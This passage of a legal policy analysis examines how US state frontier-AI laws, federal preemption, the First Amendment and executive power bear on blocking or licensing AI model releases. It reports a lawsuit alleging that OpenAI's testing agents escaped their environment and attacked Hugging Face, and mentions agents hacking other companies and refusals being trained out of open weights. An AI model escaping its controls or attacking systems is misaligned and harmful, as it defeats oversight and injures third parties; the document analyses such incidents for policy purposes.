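None of the three laws expressly lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop a release. California's attorney general may still be able to get an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. Courts have long let the state use that law to enforce other statutes, so the attorney general could argue that a launch in breach of a framework is an unlawful practice. SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law intact, which helps the argument. The developer would reply that the legislature chose a fine as the remedy.

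California is already using the Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI over how the company tests its models. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the site over roughly two and a half days. The state is asking the court to order an end to the alleged violations, the surrender of any profits from them, and payment of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

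The first page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that its agents had escaped from their testing environment, broke its internal policies, and misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests. OpenAI said in August that it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations.

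SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. If nobody was hurt, the most plausible ground for reporting it would be that a model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could argue that the agents' escape fits that description, while OpenAI could argue that the agents exploited a technical flaw and deceived no one.

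The lawsuit concerns testing rather than a release. But if a judge ordered OpenAI to stop testing powerful models without stronger safeguards, the company might release its next model later.

### A launch on January 15, 2027

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue in 2026 has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and it outperforms every other model. The company plans to offer it to customers nationwide on January 15, 2027, two weeks after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

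| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Publish a framework and carry out any review it promises | The same; also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs | File a disclosure statement and pay the fee |
| By the time of launch | Publish the transparency report | Publish the transparency report | Publish the transparency report, with its risk summaries in machine-readable form |
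| After launch | Report incidents within 15 days | Report incidents within 72 hours | Report incidents within 72 hours; hire an auditor in 2028 |

The company may have to register before January 15, because both registration rules cover developing and operating a model as well as deploying it. If the company's engineers are already working on the model in Manhattan or Chicago, the statement is due from January 1.

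One transparency report could satisfy all three states if it met the Illinois format rule. The company could post it just before opening the model to customers, without waiting for any of the states to read it.

The company must also send each state a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, by default every three months, whether or not it releases them.

Suppose the company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, that a thief has copied the weights and used them in an attack that injured several people. The company must report this to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, February 4, and to California by February 16. If more people are in imminent danger, it must alert an appropriate authority by Tuesday morning.

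If the company published the weights, it would have to complete the same paperwork before launch, because all three laws count letting outsiders copy a model as deploying it. But it would have more trouble learning about incidents afterwards, since it could not see how people used their copies.

### The order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that seeks to replace differing state rules with a light national standard. According to CSIS, the order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify such laws and asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider how federal law might displace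 some of them.

The order did not stop the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following year.

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts the Constitution, treaties and federal laws above state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. A state law is also preempted if nobody can obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to do. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law if a statute authorizes it.

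An executive order that rests on no such statute can't override state law. President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to an International Court of Justice ruling about Mexican citizens on death row, and Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It held that if Congress had not put an international obligation into effect, the president could not turn it into domestic law that overrode the state's rules.

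The administration has a better precedent in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies they sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. Like SB 53, this was a disclosure law, and the Supreme Court struck it down because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. But the president had made agreements with Germany and other countries on settling claims on such policies, and the Court has since read the case narrowly. The administration would have difficulty showing that a transparency report about a chatbot similarly interferes with diplomacy.

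A direct conflict with federal law is also unlikely. All three states let a developer redact what it must to protect national security or comply with federal law. SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The federal government could therefore override small parts of SB 53 without an act of Congress. For example, if a binding testing agreement with CAISI forbade a company to reveal certain results, the company could probably leave them out of its report.

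The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and no statute clearly gives it power over AI developers' safety reports. A federal appeals court held in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that the commission could not issue a blanket ban on state net-neutrality rules when it had disclaimed the power to impose such rules itself. The order asked the FTC to look at state laws that force models to alter truthful answers, but none of the three frontier laws does that.

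The order's financial threat could work even if its legal theory is weak, because a state might change its law to protect a grant. But the law would stay in force until the state's legislature acted. The state could also sue, since Congress, not the agencies, generally has to set the conditions on federal grants.

Congress could override state AI laws but has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws, which it would have had little reason to do if the December order had already displaced them. A bipartisan House draft would preempt state laws on model development for three years, but it has not become law.

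### The interstate-commerce argument

Unless Congress overrides state AI laws, the Justice Department's broadest argument against them is that they interfere with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have inferred from this power that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states, or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

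The argument has some appeal for AI because a developer normally releases one model for the whole country, so a California or New York rule can affect customers in Texas. If every state wrote its own rules, a developer might have to follow the strictest state's rules nationwide, and a small state could then set policy for people who can't vote there.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes this much harder to argue in court. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all of California's pork comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farms elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. Many state laws affect business elsewhere, and the Court found that its older cases had mainly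 concerned states that favored their own companies.

The three frontier laws do not appear to favor local companies. They apply the same thresholds to every developer, and some of the companies that California regulates most heavily, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are based there.

The producers also argued that the burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed the benefits to California. They lost five to four, and the majority disagreed on why. But six of the nine justices thought courts could weigh burdens against benefits in a suitable case, so the government could try this argument against an AI law.

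It would probably fail against the current laws because they impose only a modest burden. A developer can write one framework, publish one report, and follow the shortest incident-reporting deadline everywhere. Registration fees and an Illinois audit seem to cost little compared with building a frontier model. The government would have a stronger case if states' requirements began to contradict one another.

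A developer would also have a stronger case against a state that banned a release outright, as New York nearly did. A company that hosts its model could try to block users in one state, but anyone could copy open weights across the state line. The only sure way to obey the ban would be not to publish the weights anywhere, so one state would in effect decide for the country. Even then, *Ross* would help the state, since California's pork rule was also a ban with national effects. But the Court distinguished California's rule from laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state, and a developer could argue that a download from a server in Virginia to a computer in Texas is such a transaction.

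### The lawsuits so far

The prominent lawsuits over state AI laws have involved other statutes. On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. According to PPC Land, xAI argues that the law destroys its trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. A win for xAI might encourage a challenge to SB 53, which also compels disclosure. The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53 because that law lets developers redact trade secrets.

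In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI in another case, a federal challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making the government a party to the case. In July a federal proposal had criticized Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", although Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

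The department now has a second AI task force in addition to the AI Litigation Task Force, which exists to challenge state laws. The new group coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serves as its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

If the Justice Department sued over a frontier law, filing the case would not suspend the law. A company launching a model on January 15 would still have to comply unless a judge had already blocked the law.

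## What limits does the Constitution place on blocking a release?

The Constitution would probably let Congress block the release of a dangerous model through a carefully written statute. It gives the president much less power to do so alone. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers model weights or a model's answers. The closest precedents concern encryption programs, DVDs and printable guns.

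### When code counts as speech

In the 1990s, US export rules required a license to post encryption software on the internet. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley and wanted to share it with other researchers. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the license requirement violated the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was concerned only with what the code did, but the majority held that speech does not lose its protection just because it is useful.

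The panel stressed that much software is not expressive, and it took no position on object code. That September the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the larger group never settled the question. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, though other courts have used its reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing such code, but said an electronic copy might need a license. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that national security can outweigh that protection, and that courts should consider what the code can do when judging the government's reasons.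 It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

The most useful precedent for the government is the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios Inc. v. Corley* (2001). A hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and film studios sued under a copyright law. The court agreed that programs can be speech but upheld an order against posting this one. It reasoned that a computer can run a program at the click of a mouse, while a recipe has no effect until a person reads and follows it. The order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, regardless of what a programmer might learn from reading it.

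In February 2026, the Third Circuit rejected a challenge to New Jersey's restrictions on files for 3D-printing guns in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The court accepted that code can be speech, but found that Defense Distributed had not alleged enough facts to show that its own files were expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers any code that communicates something or only code with further signs of expressiveness.

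### Code that people read and numbers that machines run

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not its weights. Engineers write the algorithms in languages such as Python, and discuss and revise them. The weights are instructions to a machine, and people do not use them to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher compare the weights to object code. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* left open whether object code is protected, though Mark and Scher say it refused protection.

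Rozenshtein reaches the same conclusion in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr: handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A rule that kept people from using a model at all might violate their rights, as a ban on a video game would, even though nobody reads the game's object code. Posting weights to protest AI regulation might also be protected, but the government could still forbid it if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

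The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned in a 2024 comment to the government that courts might find that export controls on publishing model weights raise First Amendment problems and hinder scientific dialogue. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict open models.

*Corley* gives this side some support. The Second Circuit said that a work's protection doesn't depend on how easily people can understand it, and that a novel written entirely in 1s and 0s would have the same protection as one in English. Researchers also examine weights directly to learn how models work. A developer might add that it chose the values it trained into the model. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) discusses Anthropic's use of a written constitution to train Claude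 alongside *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated custom wedding websites as speech.

These arguments seem strongest for a small model that researchers publish with a paper, but most people who downloaded a record-setting model would want to run it. A court could also follow *Corley*, accept that weights are partly expressive, and still uphold a ban aimed at what the model can do.

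### Are a model's answers speech?

Users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a ban on hosted access raises the question of whether the First Amendment protects the model's answers. In *Garcia*, the lawsuit over the Character.AI app, the judge was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that a model's output is speech, and the case settled before she had to decide. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many outputs are protected. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) says the judge ruled against law and logic.

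The best argument that the First Amendment protects AI outputs rests on the listener's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on the rights of people receiving mail when it struck down a law that made Americans request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before the post office would deliver it. A chatbot's user may likewise have a right to receive its answers even if the software has no right to speak. Mark and Scher add that people use models to produce their own speech. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech and that treating them as protected would threaten safety laws.

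*Corley* discusses an earlier case about software that told traders when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers told customers to follow its signals mechanically, "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient", and the court held that the First Amendment did not protect signals meant to be used that way. By that reasoning, commands that an AI agent sends to another computer without a human reading them have a weaker claim to protection than an essay it writes for a student.

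### Levels of scrutiny

How hard a restriction is to defend depends mainly on whether it affects speech and why.

| Test | When a court uses it | What a valid rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The rule does not restrict protected speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule affects speech for reasons unrelated to its content | An important aim, without restricting substantially more speech than necessary |
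| Strict scrutiny | The rule depends on what the speech says | A compelling aim, pursued by the least restrictive means |

Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most to a rule against models that can break into computer networks, because the rule concerns what the model does. They are more likely to apply strict scrutiny to a rule against models that can explain how to make a pathogen, because the danger comes from what a person learns by reading the model's answer.

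Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive even strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. But that law covered only help for groups the government had named, so the case gives less support to a ban on publishing to everyone.

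The Supreme Court also deferred on national security in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It unanimously upheld a 2024 law that would effectively ban TikTok, an app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because the law's purpose, keeping users' data from the Chinese government, didn't depend on what users posted. It gave substantial weight to Congress's judgment, including its predictions of what China might do with the data.

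The government would cite *TikTok* to defend a law against releasing dangerous models. But the Court called its ruling narrow and relied on a foreign adversary's control of the app, a factor that would be absent if the developer were American. The Court also deferred to a law that Congress had passed after years of concern about TikTok. A letter that an agency drafted in a few days would probably get less deference.

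### Stopping speech in advance

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing scheme that stops speech before it happens. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after the speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

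In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin found that the government had met this test and blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that free speech would mean little to people killed in a nuclear war. The government could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, but no comparable statute covers model weights in general. A newspaper then published similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

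In September 2025, Mark and Scher doubted that speculative dangers from AI would justify an order like this, because the government had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs do. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported that their agents hacked into other companies' systems. These reports give the government firmer evidence of danger from AI, though the harm is much smaller than a hydrogen bomb would cause.

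A licensing scheme for speech can be lawful if it has enough safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out three:

1. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
2. The applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The censor must go to court to stop the film and must prove its case there.

In 2002 the Court held that a permit requirement does not need the *Freedman* safeguards if it applies regardless of what people say, as with a permit to hold an event in a park. The requirement must still have standards clear enough to limit officials' discretion, and a court must be able to review a refusal.

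The export rules in *Bernstein* fell well short of what the Constitution requires for licensing speech. Officials could refuse a license for almost any national security or foreign policy reason. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the application to the president, and no court could review a refusal. Current export law still bars most judicial review. If the Commerce Department required a license to publish model weights, and a court decided that weights were speech, the requirement could be challenged on the same grounds.

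### The president's power without a clear statute

A restriction that respects free speech still needs legal authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

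Congress has not authorized a general ban on releasing powerful models, so a president who ordered one could at best rely on Congress's silence. Shutting down an American company's service to American customers looks a lot like seizing a steel mill, since both interfere with a private domestic business in the name of national security.

A president would therefore usually point to an existing statute. The major questions doctrine makes that harder because, under it, courts should not read vague wording as giving the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2023 to reject President Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a federal licensing system for AI would raise a major question, and they conclude that no agency can create one under existing law.

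*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) also weakened the executive's position. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. But it based the ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, whose provisions on judicial review do not apply to export controls, so the ruling might have given little help to a customer challenging the June order against Anthropic.

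The newest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on February 20. President Trump had used IEEPA, the main sanctions statute, to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The government collected more than $200 billion from them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Court held six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The statute lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority found that this word does not ordinarily include the power to tax.

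The six justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that it applies to emergency statutes too, quoting Robert Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part. Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

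The ruling would not protect every AI model from IEEPA. IEEPA never mentions tariffs, but it expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" exports, so a president who used it to cut off a model's foreign users would have much stronger support in the text than Trump had for his tariffs. American users would have another argument against being cut off, because the majority described IEEPA's powers as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce.

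### A ban on posting weights

Suppose Congress banned publishing the weights of any model that could break into well-defended networks without human help. If a court accepted Mark and Scher's view of weights, the ban would need only a reasonable basis and would easily survive. If the court followed *Corley*, the ban would face intermediate scrutiny but probably still survive, because Congress would be targeting what the model does.

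The government would need good evidence to justify blocking a release. The Sixth Circuit said in *Junger* that the harm must be "real, not merely conjectural", and that the restriction must actually reduce it. A ban based on training compute alone would be easier to challenge, because it could cover large models that are not dangerous. Even a ban limited to dangerous models might become harder to defend within months if a foreign developer published an equally capable model that Americans could download. A ban would also be easier to defend if Congress exempted the source code and research papers, which have a much stronger claim to First Amendment protection.

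If the president or an agency imposed the ban without a statute that clearly allowed it, a court could strike it down without deciding whether weights are speech. A state ban would not face that problem, because *Youngstown* and the major questions doctrine limit only the federal executive, but it would still be subject to the First Amendment.

### A license for hosted access

Congress would have to pass a new statute to require a federal license for hosted access, at least for American users. The license would raise a harder speech question than a ban on releasing weights, because millions of people read and write through hosted models. Congress could reduce the risk of a court striking it down by basing licensing on narrow tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and by giving officials a deadline and developers a quick appeal to a court.

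A review that lasted months, as the FDA's reviews of new drugs do, would be hard to call brief. The federal government's current review of models would also be a poor template, because its standards are secret and a rejected developer would struggle to show that officials had misapplied them.

Clear limits matter even more because officials could use licensing to control what models say. Londoño warns that the risk of political retaliation is particularly high for products that people use to create expressive content. Refusing a license because officials disliked a model's answers about politics would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, even if the statute itself were valid.

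### A duty to test and report

A duty to test a model and report the results is the easiest of the three measures to defend, because the developer can still release the model. Running a safety test is conduct, and the government often requires companies to test products. But a requirement to report the results compels speech, and the First Amendment also limits the government's power to do that.

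Courts more readily uphold requirements that a company disclose plain facts about what it sells. A requirement to publish a model's score on a standard hacking test would probably survive, but a requirement to give an opinion on a disputed subject is more likely to be struck down. Coleman (2026), in slides for a Kentucky legislative committee, warns that courts often strike down disclosure rules that are subjective, editorial or too burdensome, and cites *NetChoice v. Bonta*. In that 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material.

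The state frontier laws fall in between. They require both test results, which are factual, and assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve judgment. A state could argue that estimating the chance of a cyberattack is much more of an engineering question than deciding what is harmful for a child to read. Having developers report only to officials would not remove the problem. The California businesses had to give their reports to the attorney general only on request, and the court still treated the requirement as compelled speech.

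## Which releases do the existing rules miss?

The rules on disclosure and government review work poorly for four kinds of model: one that its developer keeps for itself, one whose weights are already public, one from a foreign company, and one that sets performance records but falls outside the legal definitions. Criminal law and civil liability can still apply to all four, but mostly after someone has been hurt.

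### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer finishes training a record-setting model in January and never gives customers access to it. Until July, its engineers use the model to write code, run experiments and train a successor. Something like this is already happening. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that, in one week of September 2026, two disclosures from leading labs described AI increasingly building the next version of itself.

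Most of the rules depend on a developer releasing a model or planning to. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a transparency report is due when a developer makes a model "available to a third party". The company's own engineers are not a third party, so giving them the model does not trigger the report. The 30-day review in the June executive order is counted back from a planned release to partners, so it has no start date if the developer plans no release.

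SB 53 has some rules on internal use. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. It must also explain how it reviews those risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", a phrase the law does not define. The company must then follow its framework. It must send the state risk summaries every quarter or on "another reasonable schedule", according to a California Legislature analysis. It must also state in any incident report whether internal use was involved, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

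The summaries are confidential, and SB 53 doesn't let the state stop the use they describe. They also cover risk, not how much of the company's research the model does. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that the transparency laws passed so far don't focus on signs of progress in automating AI research. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

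The voluntary September accord covers training as well as deployment, but none of the four layers Mascellino describes includes a report to the government on how a company uses an unreleased model.

In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors binding AI rules, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The proposal would let the federal government see more of this work while Jay Clayton's task force shapes the government's relationship with developers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

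Americans for Responsible Innovation had described one such system in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Developers would file confidential reports every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change, much as listed companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They would have to disclose what share of their computing power goes to autonomous research and what share of the AI's output a person checks. No company would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. The paper also defines "deployment" to include internal use, so its safety standards would apply before any release.

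The July attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to close this gap, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test of an unreleased model. The blueprint adds that human oversight of AI research shrinks as automation grows, so the government will find it harder to start monitoring it later. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for closer examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

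However, criminals can't log in to a model that a company uses only internally, and the company can switch it off. Developers also have to run a model to test whether it is dangerous, so requiring permission before any internal use could delay safety testing. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls for more transparency about automated research but warns against building a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. These are reasons to be wary of licensing internal use, but they are much weaker objections to disclosure, which doesn't delay testing or use.

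### Weights that nobody can take back

Suppose a company publishes the weights of the most capable model yet on Monday, and on Friday researchers discover that it can break into hospital networks. By then thousands of people in dozens of countries may have downloaded the weights.

A judge could order the developer to stop distributing the weights, and perhaps order Hugging Face to remove the file. But a court order generally binds only the parties to a case and people acting together with them, so it wouldn't bind a stranger who had already downloaded the file. An American court also has little power over a downloader in another country. Export controls, which officials used against Anthropic, are no better suited to the problem, because they don't apply to technology and software that are already "published".

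Lawmakers have not solved this problem. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but its final text covered only copies under the developer's control. CSIS reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires a shutdown capability. The August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would let senior federal officials halt a release or recall a model from service in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Once a model's weights had been published openly, it would be too late to halt the release, and a recall would have almost no effect.

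So any check has to happen before the weights are published, but existing law doesn't require an outside one. The federal framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, and state law lets a developer post its required transparency report at the same time as the weights.

The exemption for published material is deliberate, at least in export law, where it protects the open exchange of research. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu, to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

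Another defense, that publishing an open model adds little danger because open models trail the best closed ones, is only partly convincing even now. A hosted model may refuse to help with an attack, while someone who has downloaded a slightly weaker model can train the refusals out of it. The defense doesn't apply at all to an open model that is more capable than the best closed ones.

### A frontier model from Beijing

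TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the Chinese company put the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face in early November 2026. The model has about 3 trillion weights. According to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026), it outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Closed American models still led overall, but the next Chinese release might surpass them.

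American law placed few restrictions on the publication itself. Export controls mainly restrict what leaves the United States, and a Chinese company was sending its own work into the country. Even the control on model weights that BIS repealed two weeks later had excluded open-weight models.

White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios has claimed that Moonshot violated US export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3, the model K3.1 Pro builds on. If he is right, the government could pursue the companies that supplied or received the chips. But because the violation would concern the hardware, it probably would not make it illegal for an American to download the weights.

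The wording of SB 53 could cover Moonshot. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and it makes no exception for foreign developers. If K3.1 Pro took more than 10^26 operations to train, California could argue that Moonshot owed a transparency report because Californians can download the model. The state would have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction over a company based in China, and then collect any fine.

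The same definition leaves out American companies that only host a model. A cloud company in Seattle could sell access to K3.1 Pro across the country without being a frontier developer, because it did not train the model. CSIS confirms that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers. If the company fine-tuned the model first, its position would be less clear. California counts the computing power used for the original training run and later modifications, but the statute is unclear on whether a company must count training that someone else did.

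No general federal law stops Americans from using the model. The Commerce Department could try to ban it under Executive Order 13873, the 2019 order on foreign adversaries' technology. The government can also keep such models out of its own systems.

Kimi K3 had already set off a debate in Silicon Valley in July over banning Chinese open models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) links the debate to Washington's worries about China's progress. Supporters of restrictions can point out that rules for American developers achieve less if customers can get the same abilities from a Chinese developer. A foreign developer might also have hidden a flaw in the weights that its government could exploit.

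The commentary ChinaTechNews carried argues that a ban would backfire because developers everywhere else would keep using the models, American researchers would fall behind, and attackers abroad would still have them. The argument seems right about attackers, who would be unlikely to obey a ban, but it is less persuasive about hosting. If the government found a hidden flaw in a model, it could realistically stop American cloud companies from running it for hospitals or banks.

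For now, Americans depend on precautions that Moonshot chooses to take. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before it released the weights. No American rule required it to do so. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

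### Record-setting models outside the definitions

A model can also fall outside the rules because of its size, the company releasing it or what it is best at. Each model below is hypothetical and better than every other model in at least one important respect.

| Model | California's SB 53 | Federal cyber designation |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall; 2.4 × 10^25 operations; rich developer | Not a frontier model | Possible |
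| Best overall; 3 × 10^26 operations; startup with $20 million in revenue | Lighter duties only | Possible |
| Best in biology, average at hacking; 3 × 10^26 operations; rich developer | Full duties | Unlikely |

The first model shows how much a threshold "greater than 10^26" operations depends on a model's design. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × (parameters used per token) × (tokens of training data),

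where a token is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. If every parameter works on every token, training takes about 7.2 × 10^26 operations, seven times the threshold. But many recent models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. If this one uses 100 billion, training takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. With good enough data and methods, the second version could beat every other model without being a frontier model under any of the three state laws.

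A developer can also make a finished model more capable with better scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) therefore recommends choosing which developers to review rather than which models.

The second model crosses the compute threshold, but its developer does not count as large. Investment does not count as revenue, so a startup could raise $3 billion, spend most of it on one training run and still have to provide only a basic transparency report and incident reports. If its revenue then rose to $2 billion in 2027, the heavier duties would begin only in 2028, because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue.

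The August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would replace the revenue test with one based on whether the developer spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. That would cover the startup but still miss the efficient model, because the blueprint keeps the 10^26 compute threshold for now. The group accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and wants regulators to switch to a definition based on capabilities once they have a workable one.

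Lawmakers chose these proxies because a developer can calculate its compute before training, and a revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively benign models. CSIS reports that the European Union uses lower thresholds and lets officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. That approach would cover much of what the U.S. rules miss, but a company might not learn that it was covered until it had built the model.

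The third model falls outside the federal test, which measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could work for weeks without supervision would also fall outside it if its hacking skills were ordinary. An American developer that filtered its training data more thoroughly than Moonshot did might even avoid the designation with a model that led in every other capability.

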